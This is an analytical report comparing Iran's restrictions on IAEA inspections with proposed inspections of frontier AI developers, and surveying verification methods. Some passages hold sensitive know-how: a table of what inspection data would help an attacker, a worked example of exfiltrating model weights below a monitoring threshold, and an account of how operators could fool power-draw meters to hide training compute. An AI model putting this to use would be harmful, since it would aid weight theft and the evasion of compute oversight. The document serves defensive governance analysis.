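| June 2010: two inspectors refused | Ali-Mohammadi's killing, five months earlier | Security Council sanctions, one day earlier | "False and wrong statements" in an Agency report |
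| December 2020: law ending extra access from February 2021 | Fakhrizadeh's killing, five days before the vote | Board resolution, June 2020 | Sanctions |
| April 2021: part of the Natanz plant closed | Sabotage at the plant, the same month | Board resolution, June 2020 | Safety and security |
| June 2021: cameras removed at Karaj, then replacements refused | Attack on the workshop, just before | Board resolution, June 2020 | Broken promises under the 2015 deal, then a security investigation |
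| June 2022: 27 cameras removed | Karaj, a year earlier | Board resolution, the same week | The Agency's failure to appreciate Iran's goodwill |
| September 2023: experienced inspectors removed | Karaj, over two years earlier | Western criticism at the Board, the same week | Four governments' misuse of the Board |
| June 2025: suspension law | War, which ended the day before | Board finding of non-compliance, 13 days earlier | Security of sites and scientists, and the right to enrich |
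| August 2025: two inspectors refused | War, seven weeks earlier | Board finding, two months earlier | Fordow design pages taken to Vienna |
| November 2025: Cairo arrangement ended | War, five months earlier | Board resolution, the same day | The resolution |
| Mid-2026: no access to undamaged plants in Tehran | War that began in February | Board resolution, 10 June | Attacks and threats |
| November 2026: talks on inspections refused | Fighting still going on | Referral to the Security Council, 9 September | American threats |

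Neither explanation accounts for every restriction in the table. The restrictions of 2010, 2022, 2023 and November 2025 came within days of a censure and months or years after the latest attack, and Iran gave political reasons for most of them. In April 2021, at Karaj and in June 2025, Iran acted immediately after an attack and cited security, although at Karaj it cited security only later. The law of December 2020 is harder to classify, because parliament passed it days after a killing but attached only economic conditions to the return of inspectors. In 2026 attacks and censures came so close together that the dates do not favor either explanation.

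Until 2025, Iran mostly responded to IAEA board votes by withdrawing inspectors or monitoring that it considered voluntary, and to attacks by closing the attacked site to inspectors. After the bombing of June 2025, it kept inspectors out of all the damaged plants regardless of what the board did. Bargaining explains the earlier pattern fairly well, but fear of attack explains more of Iran's behavior since the bombing.

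The timing should be interpreted with some caution. The Board meets several times a year, so the coincidence in September 2023 is weaker evidence than a restriction imposed on the day of a resolution. The New York Times reported a drone attack in late May 2022 on Parchin, a military complex. Counting it would shorten the gap between the preceding attack and the removal of the 27 cameras from a year to about two weeks. Some attacks, including the killings of 2011 and 2012, led to no lasting restriction.

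Suspicion of leaks plays a small part in Iran's stated reasons for restricting access. Iran cited the possible misuse of Agency equipment or documents only at Karaj and in August 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran raised the same worry in its November 2026 letter about the American reward, but gave the threat of attack as its reason for refusing talks. The belief that inspectors were spying may have influenced Iranian officials more than they admitted in formal letters. On the record, though, it led the Agency to lose access to one workshop for about six months and to lose two inspectors.

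### Evidence of bargaining and concealment

Iran has openly made inspections part of a larger bargain. According to the Agency's report in Tabnak, the memorandum of June 2026 called for a final agreement to decide what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium, with dilution on site under the Agency's supervision as one option. Diluting it there would have brought inspectors to the material whose location Iran most needs to protect. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

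President Pezeshkian told Fox News in September that Iran would submit to verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November Gharibabadi, by then deputy foreign minister, said inspectors could not enter the damaged plants until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

But a frightened government might make the same offer, since a peace settlement would reduce the risk of attack as well as bring sanctions relief. In the model, a settlement raises B and lowers p. Demands that have nothing to do with security are better evidence of bargaining. All the conditions on inspections in the 2020 law were of this kind, but a demand to end the war plainly is not.

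Judging by Iran's response to practical proposals, procedure was probably not the main obstacle to access, although American threats were a real one. In August 2026 Eslami said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites without an approved protocol for inspections in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In a September note published by Mehr News, Iran's mission in Vienna added that the country's safeguards agreement has no provisions for war. On 27 October Grossi told the Security Council that revising the Cairo arrangement could help solve the practical problems at the damaged plants, and that the Agency would consider Iran's legitimate security concerns. This was close to what Eslami had asked for, but a week later Iran wrote that American threats ruled out normal safeguards.

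The best evidence of concealment is from an earlier period, when Iran made parts for advanced centrifuges at Karaj while the Agency had no working cameras there. Iran benefited from that gap, whatever its reason for creating it. But in October 2026, Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the plants damaged in the two wars. That is reassuring about those plants, but inspectors have never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan or the tunnels under Pickaxe Mountain.

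### How governments and analysts see it

Iranian officials accuse their opponents, in turn, of using a pretext. After the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, Gharibabadi wrote that Iran's opponents had attacked its facilities, disrupted verification and then used the disruption "as a pretext to issue a resolution", as quoted in Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance*. In November, Najafi complained that the Agency was reversing cause and effect, in remarks carried by Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. His complaint is fair about how the Agency first lost track of the uranium, but Iran's refusals have prolonged the gap, and the Agency had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021, four years before the air strikes.

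Najafi also said Iran would judge each request for access separately and reconsider which designated inspectors it admitted. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* reports that he claimed Iran had a legal right to suspend its safeguards obligations but had not yet used it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 suspension law.

The Western powers say that Iran's obligations apply whatever its motives. Wells Griffith, the American ambassador to the Agency, told the Board in September on behalf of the United States, Britain, France and Germany that "safeguards obligations are not optional". The Agency agrees that Iran cannot suspend its agreement, but has also acknowledged that the attacks "created an unprecedented situation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The legal argument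 is strong, but it does not reduce the risk that Iran sees in admitting inspectors, and one of the four governments making it is threatening to bomb Iran.

Russia, China and Niger voted against the September referral, which passed with 23 votes in favour and eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In a joint statement with Iran that month, Russia and China said the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Iran, Russia and China went further in November, saying that verification could fully resume only after the attacks and threats had stopped and Iran had received "credible assurances" that they would not recur, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. They did not explain what would make an assurance credible. The United States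 cannot prove that it will never attack again, just as the Agency cannot prove that nobody has leaked inspection data, so a strict reading of this condition could keep inspectors out indefinitely.

The Arms Control Association article by Kelsey Davenport and Shaghayegh Chris Rostampour traces the suspension of cooperation to the strikes of June 2025, which it calls illegal. It also reports that Iran will resume inspections only as part of a broader agreement. The article does not judge whether Iran is withholding access out of fear or as a bargaining tactic, and Iran's conduct since the bombing gives little reason to think only one of these is the motive.

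## What inspectors of an AI developer would learn and how an attacker could use it

No international agency inspects AI developers as the IAEA inspects enrichment plants, but researchers have drafted rules for one. The drafts mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, which developers train on thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres that house the chips and the offices of the people who write the code. Some of what they learned could help an attacker bomb a building, steal a model or find a researcher.

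### What inspectors would check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes what inspectors could do at each kind of site. In a data centre, they would compare the chips' identifying numbers with a declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs, look for tampering, examine records of large training runs and check that the operator had taken the required security measures. In a chip factory, they could estimate output from the floor area and the number of lithography machines. At a developer's offices, they would review code, check safeguards and interview key staff about security concerns.

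Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and their draft treaty would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforced it. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved them in writing. The main inspection powers are these:

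- **Training runs (Article IV):** the developer shows inspectors all its training code and data, with an estimate of the computation required.
- **Chips (Article V):** each country registers the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnections of its AI chips, updates the register at least every 90 days, and gives 14 days' notice before moving any.
- **Data centres (Article VII):** the coalition continuously monitors how operators use the chips, through inspectors, cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.
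- **Researchers (Article IX):** American and Chinese officials may interview them, follow changes in their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations.
- **Suspected sites (Article X):** a country must open a site within 24 hours of a demand, up to 20 times a year.

The register would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

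Proposals published in 2026 keep most of these ideas. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight schemes from the previous few years. Seven included on-site inspectors, seven included a register of chip locations, and four included interviews or other human intelligence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as feasible now, though labour-intensive. It cites an earlier judgement that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with destructive testing of sample chips, are not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on exported chips first and classifies on-site inspection as "invasive".

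Inspectors would also need to know how a developer protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described a gradual path in which developers first report their physical and computer security to their own governments. An International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would later monitor compliance and try out data-centre inspections.

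### Who would receive the information

Wasil, Reed and colleagues include no formal confidentiality clause, but they suggest that inspectors might receive only enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run, without seeing exactly what tasks the chips were performing. Governments have rejected inspections over confidentiality before. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected one proposed way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might expose proprietary information.

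Under the draft treaty, developers may supervise inspectors' access to training data, log it and prevent copying. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training facility. IAEA inspectors broke a similar rule by mistake at Fordow in May 2025, when they took design pages to Vienna. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, may rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. After a challenge inspection, the inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the treaty.

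Another clause in Article X undoes much of this. The coalition's technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on reaching their own conclusions from the evidence. They may be right, but the clause protects secrets less than Iran's safeguards agreement, which requires the IAEA to limit what it tells its Board.

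The draft is also unclear about model weights. An inspector could not carry them out of the building, but the technical body could ask the developer for "checkpoints", saved copies of the model, including the finished version. Under Article X, these would seem to be passed to the US and Chinese governments. But Article XIII, which deals with testing, bars governments from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The drafters would have to settle which rule applies. The checkpoints would come from fairly small models, since the treaty bans larger training runs, but bigger models trained before it took effect could still be running in the data centres that inspectors visit.

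Under Article XII, the governments that receive this information may also use force. If there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, a member may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy them by military action. Except in emergencies, it should try sanctions and other measures first. Scher and colleagues give the Stuxnet worm and the June 2025 air strikes on Iran as precedents. Iran has had to argue that a Board member might use inspection findings to choose targets, whereas a country joining this treaty would agree in advance that its inspectors' governments could attack its data centres in some circumstances.

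### Sorting the information by its use to an attacker

The table sorts what inspectors would learn by how an attacker might use it. The sorting is a judgement, and some items could serve more than one purpose.

| Attacker's aim | Useful information | Where inspectors would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage or disable a data centre | Power supply, cooling, layout, and which hall houses which chips | Site visits, power and heat measurements, the chip register |
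| Intercept chips on the road | Dates, routes and guards | Notices of planned transfers |
| Steal model weights | Where the weights are, network paths out of the building, who can open the files, known security gaps | Security reviews, network measurements, activity logs |
| Recruit, threaten or harm staff | Names, roles, employers and grievances | Interviews, employment monitoring, reports from whistleblowers |

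A data centre needs constant power and cooling, so an attacker can stop it without touching the chips. Much of the power and cooling equipment is visible from above. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling infrastructure is the main feature that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. Inspectors would also see the equipment indoors, such as switchgear and backup batteries, and might know which hall was running a particular training job.

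The treaty would also make some sites more attractive targets. It requires countries to gather their chips into a limited number of monitored facilities, partly because, as Scher and colleagues write, "Consolidated assets are easier to surveil and disable if necessary." Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an advantage that an operator could cut the power to every chip in such a building from a single point. A saboteur would want to know where that point was. The draft also allows for a mechanism for the treaty's governing council to switch off chips remotely, and anyone who gained control of that mechanism could disable a data centre without bombing it.

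For a thief, the most useful document would probably be the developer's own account of its security, especially any weaknesses the inspectors found. The following example is illustrative. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, so the whole file is 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying it would take:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

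The transfer would take about 13 minutes, but one that large might set off an alarm. A thief who knew that the operator's monitoring ignored anything slower than 10 megabits per second could send the file out unnoticed in a little over nine days. The file would also fit on a pocket-sized drive, which is one reason to stop inspectors from taking storage devices out.

Some verification equipment would sit on the route stolen weights would take. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between a data centre and the internet, because all the cluster's outside traffic passes through it. Inspectors would then know where that link was and how the operator monitored it. Belfield judged in 2024 that no AI company had security likely to stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone a government. Companies may have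 improved since, but a state that could already break in would use inspection data mainly to save time or avoid detection.

Interviews would tell a foreign government more about which researchers matter than about who they are, because many of their names are already public. Scher and colleagues used public lists to count contributors, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. An interviewer could find out who has access to the weights, who would be hard to replace and who is unhappy at work. The researcher's own government could have someone in the room, but the interviewer and the researcher would still have met.

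The draft treaty also requires governments to offer asylum to people who report violations, and to their families. An inspected state could see this as similar to the American offer of money and relocation to informants on Iran's nuclear programme. Scher and colleagues considered adding payments, but noted that other countries might see them as rewards for defection.

### Why a government might attack an AI project

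The best-known argument that governments would sabotage each other's AI projects is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger them all. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop such a project before it succeeded.

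Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think sabotage would be fairly easy. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then move on to power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. A government that expected this would gain little by racing ahead, so it might hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

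In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold disputed the assumption that governments can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Deterrence of this kind works only if they can. He argued that they would have to rely on indirect signs such as chips and data centres, and might miss a breakthrough in a small project or attack a large one that posed no threat.

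Inspections would partly solve Arnold's problem. If inspectors could confirm that a huge data centre was only running old models, its owner's rivals would have less reason to bomb it. But if inspectors found a forbidden training run, they would also have identified a target and perhaps learned how many weeks remained before the run finished, which could make an attack more effective.

Iran's experience is another reason to doubt that sabotage would work as well as the theory suggests. Stuxnet stopped enrichment only briefly, and after the June 2025 bombing the IAEA could no longer find the uranium. An attack on a data centre might similarly destroy the chips but leave a copy of the weights where no inspector could see it.

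### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Governments have already attacked data centres in war, and Iran's attack is the clearest case. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

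AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. The Emirati region had three and could survive the loss of one, but the strikes disabled two. Ride-hailing, payment and banking services failed across the Gulf. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the damaged sites were still offline in mid-September, and Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost their data.

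Iran found these buildings without help from AI inspectors, since no treaty had sent any there. AP noted that Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centres it has, but quoted Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that such facilities are hard to hide. Their guards, fences and alarms are meant to keep out intruders and do not protect against missiles.

Iran may have known much less about what was inside. The Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. AWS declined to comment. Tom's Hardware reported that an American Air Force contractor said the government kept its classified work in facilities used only by the United States, though the strikes might have affected some contractors' data. An inspector's record of which customer or training run was in which building would have been useful to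 the Guards, and satellites could not have supplied it.

These were general cloud-computing sites, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop an AI project. But the strikes show that a state at war will bomb commercial data centres and that a few drones can put them out of action for months. The United States and China would be far more cautious about bombing each other because both have nuclear weapons, so hacking or theft seems more likely between them. Countries that host data centres but have no nuclear deterrent have more reason to fear an air strike.

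### How AI sites compare with Iran's nuclear plants

**Location.** A register would tell a capable attacker little about the largest data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find those drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. The research group Epoch AI has used public sources to identify sites that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Smaller sites are much harder to find. At about one kilowatt per chip, the smallest cluster covered by the draft treaty's register would use about 16 kilowatts, no more than a few electric heaters. A register could reveal the location of such a site, and the secrecy of that location is its only protection, as it is for Iran's missing uranium.

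**Buildings.** Fordow is deep underground, so an attacker would value details of its halls and supports. Most data centres are above ground, and an attacker can wreck one with a missile without knowing its layout. Inside knowledge would matter more to a saboteur trying to stop one training run quietly, or to an attacker choosing among several similar halls. In both cases the owner cannot move the building after a leak, but it can add backup power or spread its work across several sites.

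An inventory check should reveal that uranium is missing, but it would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place. A government could in principle recover stolen uranium, but it could never be sure that it had deleted every copy of a stolen model. A leak that led to such a theft would therefore do permanent damage, although the model would lose value as developers produced better ones.

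Information about computer security goes out of date faster than information about buildings. The layout of Fordow remained useful to an attacker for as long as the plant stood. But if inspectors learn that an old account can still access a model's weights, the developer can close the account the same day, which makes the inspectors' notes almost useless to a thief. The developer has to know about the weakness, though, and repair it before a thief uses it. An inspection could even improve security if the inspectors reported what they found to the developer first.

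In both AI and nuclear work, a small number of specialists would be hard to replace. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. They cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. The Israeli planners' final list of Iranian nuclear scientists reportedly had a similar number of names. AI researchers are easier to identify because many publish under their own names and speak at conferences, whereas Iran tried to keep some of its scientists hidden.

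An inspector who revealed which few dozen of those names mattered most would give away more than one who supplied the whole list. As in Iran, an attacker would still have to find out where these people were. Harm to AI researchers is also a more speculative danger than an attack on a data centre, and a foreign intelligence service would usually gain more by recruiting them than by harming them.

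## Ways to limit leaks and distrust in AI inspections

Information can leave an inspected site in a camera's recordings, an inspector's memory, a stolen file or a report that a hostile government is entitled to read. Iran has complained about all four, and no single measure deals with them all. Nuclear inspectors have tried simple and mostly cheap measures. Researchers have proposed measures for AI inspections that could protect much more, but most exist only as designs or laboratory tests.

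### Measures from nuclear inspection

Under the 2021 arrangement, the Agency's camera recordings stayed in Iran, so nobody could leak them from Vienna. But Iran still began to suspect the cameras at Karaj after their recordings had been in the country for months. The arrangement also did not limit what inspectors remembered or what the Agency published. It delays detection, because the verifier learns of a violation only when the host releases the recordings, which Iran never did. An AI agreement could set dates on which both sides open the recordings together, and treat a missed date as a violation. The dates would have to be close together, because a training run can finish within weeks.

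Letting a government veto individual inspectors addresses charges like Moslehi's in 2010 that some of them were spies, but the veto doesn't cover the analysts in Vienna, and former inspectors still remember the buildings they visited. Vetoes can also deprive the verifier of its best people, as in 2023, when Iran removed about a third of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. An AI agreement could allow each government a fixed number of refusals a year, enough to exclude a few people but not a whole team. But a government that had used up its refusals might have to admit someone it believed to be a spy.

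Leaving staff names out of reports would have met part of Soltanieh's complaint in 2011, when the Agency named Fakhrizadeh and said where he had moved his office. It would not have protected Abbasi-Davani, whom the Security Council had already named. Omitting a name may also achieve little if the report gives the person's job title or cites their conference paper. Omitting names barely hinders a verifier that is measuring how much uranium a plant holds or how much computation a data centre has used. It is a bigger problem when the verifier suspects particular people, because a governing board can hardly weigh evidence about someone it cannot identify.

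Of these measures, only restricting what the Board sees addresses Iran's November 2026 argument that the United States lawfully learns the inspectors' findings as a Board member. Governments have mostly asked for milder measures. In June 2020 Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, complained that confidential reports on Iran became public as soon as they appeared on the Board's restricted website. In *Statement by Russian Governor of the IAEA Board of Governors*, Ulyanov (2020) said the Agency's staff should have devised practical measures against such leaks long ago. Six months later Gharibabadi called on the Agency to revise its confidentiality mechanisms, including its use of the GovAtom website, according to Press TV (2020).

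Better website security might keep the reports from journalists, but the American delegation would still read them. To keep a location from the United States, the Agency would have to leave it out of its reports. The Board would then have to accept a conclusion it could not check about a country many of its members distrust. The American and Chinese governments would probably find this even harder to accept in an AI agreement, which is why Scher and colleagues give both governments everything the inspectors collect.

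### The India–Pakistan agreement

Governments can also agree not to attack the sites they disclose to each other. In December 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. The agreement, in force since 1991, covers reactors, plants that make fuel, enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January since 1992, the two governments have exchanged lists of these sites, with the latitude and longitude of each. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and again in May 2025, but neither is known to have attacked a site on the other's list.

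The lists contain the kind of information that Iran fears giving away, but here the countries share it so that each other's air force knows what to avoid. A government also has some reason to declare a site, because it is hard to invoke the promise not to attack for a place kept secret. But the agreement provides for no inspections, so neither government can check that the other's list is complete. The two countries' restraint may also owe more to their nuclear weapons than to the lists.

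A promise of this kind would have answered Iran's oldest request, in 2005, that the Agency take the threat of armed attack into account, but it would have had to come from Israel and the United States, not the Agency. In an AI agreement, governments could exchange lists of their largest data centres at little risk, since satellites can find these anyway. Such a promise would conflict with Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which allows members to destroy chips by force after a serious violation. The drafters would have to state that a serious violation ends the protection, and who decides when one has occurred.

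### Letting only a yes or no leave the building

Nuclear inspectors usually send their measurements and samples to their own headquarters. For AI, several researchers propose doing the analysis on the host's premises and letting only the result leave. The host and the verifier would set up a small computer cluster that both had examined and sealed. The host would load its activity logs, code and model weights onto the cluster. A program that both sides had approved would test whether these complied with the agreement, show "yes" or "no", and erase the data.

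This would largely answer Iran's argument about the Board, because the United States would read only one word. It would also answer Eslami's charge that Grossi was passing on information, since Grossi would have very little to pass on. Nabavian's charge about chips in inspectors' shoes would remain, because someone from the verifier's side would still have to visit the cluster and check the seals.

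Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the verifier may ask enough questions. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities. A verifier who could ask questions like "Is the model in the north hall?" would soon have a map of the building, so both sides must agree on the questions in advance and limit their number.

That limit is also the main drawback for the verifier. Inspectors learned about the suspected uranium metal research in Tehran in January 2010 because someone at the laboratory mentioned it. A machine confined to agreed questions would not have detected it.

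The technology is not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 20 ways of checking large-scale AI work and draws on interviews with 18 experts. It lists small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things that still have to be built. Another unsolved problem is how to detect code and data that a host has designed to pass the test falsely.

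### Chips that attest to their use

A host could also prove what its own chips are running. Some processors have an enclave, a protected area that can show outsiders which software is inside it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how the proof works. The manufacturer burns a unique secret number into each chip. When software loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it using the secret number. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then builds the same software from public source code and compares the hashes. If they match, the verifier knows which program will handle the host's data without seeing the data.

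Both sides have to trust the manufacturer. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips, anyone who obtains them could forge a proof. Iran had a similar worry about the cameras the Agency supplied at Karaj. The Agency could calm that dispute by handing over a sample camera, but a modern chip is much harder to examine. The Chinese government might well refuse to rely on chips from an American company, even if they were certified.

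Attestation also works only on a small scale so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that current enclaves on AI chips did not support jobs running across several chips, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Nvidia had said it would add support for them. *Beyond Training* looked in September 2026 at whether AI companies offered attestation to customers who use their finished models. Google sold computing services with enclaves but did not extend them to its Gemini models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented any such service.

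### Devices on the network cables

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and colleagues, describes a system intended to avoid trusting any single processor. A device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would hash the data passing through. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data at a separate secure facility. Computers there would rerun the work to check whether the operator had described it truthfully. If the operator had changed its records in the meantime, they would no longer match the hashes.

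The verifier does not need to check everything. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance, however much data the centre handles.

The design protects the host with an optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light. The splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. This would have been the best answer to Iran's suspicion that attackers had used the cameras at Karaj, because Iran could have watched the cameras' output instead of relying on Grossi's word. It would not have answered the charges against inspectors, since they would still be needed to make sure that no other cable left the building.

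The device would also give the verifier only partial assurance. It would make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables, but it would not detect the work itself or stop someone from carrying the results out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

### Cryptographic proofs about a training run

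A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it trained a model as it had declared, while keeping the weights and training data secret.

Proving every step of the training takes too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a fairly small image-recognition model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

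Liang and colleagues therefore prove something about the finished model instead. Their method has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a test, such as how well the model predicts text or whether it refuses dangerous requests, and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The developer sends a "commitment" to the weights, which works like a sealed envelope: it hides them but prevents the developer from changing them later.
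3. Only then does the auditor choose the texts for the test, so the developer cannot prepare the model for them.
4. The developer runs the test and sends the score with a proof that the committed model produced it. The auditor accepts or rejects.

Proving the main calculations of a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. These times come from tests of separate components, and leading models are much larger.

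This method would suit an agreement that required developers to test models for dangerous abilities. Inspectors would not need to handle the weights, so they could not take them away by mistake, as IAEA inspectors did with the design pages from Fordow. But the proof does not show how much computation the training used or whether the developer has another, undisclosed model. It also does not address Iran's charges about power lines, buildings or staff.

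### Documents that identify the leaker

None of these methods deals with readers leaking confidential reports to the press, which Iran has complained about since 2005. The Agency could make each copy slightly different so that it could trace a leaked copy to its recipient.

The Agency could trace leaks by giving each recipient a report with a different combination of facts, which would remain if the leaker retyped the text, unlike changes to a few commas. *SemTrace* (2026) describes a method it could adapt, designed to show whether an AI model has read a protected document. The document's owner finds pairs of true statements that the document supports and chooses one from each pair. An instruction then asks the model to mention the chosen facts in what it writes, so their combination in its text shows that it read the protected copy. For human readers, the Agency could instead leave one fact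 of each pair out of the report itself. If a pair consisted of the date of a visit and the number of inspectors, some copies would give only the date and others only the number. To balance the marks, each copy would include the first fact from half of the pairs and the second from the other half. Eight pairs allow 70 different copies, enough for the 35 members of the Board. Fourteen pairs allow 3,432, enough for the more than 1,000 GovAtom users that Iran counted in 2021.

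Two readers could defeat such marks by comparing their copies and removing the differences. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) tested this kind of collusion on sound recordings with five marking systems. Averaging two copies could severely weaken tracing, and in some cases the mark identified someone who had not taken part. Marks in documents may behave differently, but a false match could lead the Agency to accuse an innocent member government of leaking.

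Marked copies might have shown who gave Reuters the report of December 2020, if the story repeated enough of the chosen facts. They could also have helped test Fars's claim that Israel held Iran's confidential letters, if Iran had produced one with a mark. But a mark cannot show whether the recipient gave the copy away or a spy stole it, and it would not identify someone who leaks from memory. The Agency would also have to write differing versions of its reports without misleading anyone, which would be awkward when the Board is negotiating over their exact wording.

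### Checking a computation limit without a floor plan

The following example is illustrative and combines several of these methods. Suppose that an agreement limits any training run to 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A data centre has 1,000 AI chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives the formula for the computation used:

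operations = peak speed per chip × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips

In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the chips could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 per cent of full speed they would reach the limit in about a month, so the verifier cannot simply rely on the centre being small. The operator declares one training run of 2 × 10²³ operations and says that the chips otherwise only answered users' questions. The check could work like this:

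1. Escorted inspectors count the chips and fit a sealed meter to the hall's power supply. The operator may cover other equipment, and the inspectors take away only the number of chips.
2. The operator keeps a log of every job, with a number instead of the names of staff or rooms. Each day it gives the verifier a hash of the log.
3. At the end of the month, the verifier picks jobs at random.
4. A sealed cluster on the premises reruns those jobs, and measures how much computation and electricity they need.
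5. The cluster adds the declared training to the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter readings would allow. If the total is below 10²⁴, it shows "below the limit". Otherwise it shows "not proven".

Step 4 is essential because a power meter alone reveals little about computation. Wasil and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the total energy reaching a data centre could give a reasonable estimate of its operations, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how well this works against an operator who cheats. The energy per operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If a declared job could legitimately use anything from 50 to 100 units of energy, the operator can run it on 50 and use the other 50 for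 secret training, and the meter will still read 100.

Kimpson and colleagues found that, in the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to the machine's entire declared capacity. Rerunning declared work and restricting how the chips operate reduced the possible hidden work to a few per cent. They measured individual chips in a laboratory, so the figure might be higher for a whole data centre.

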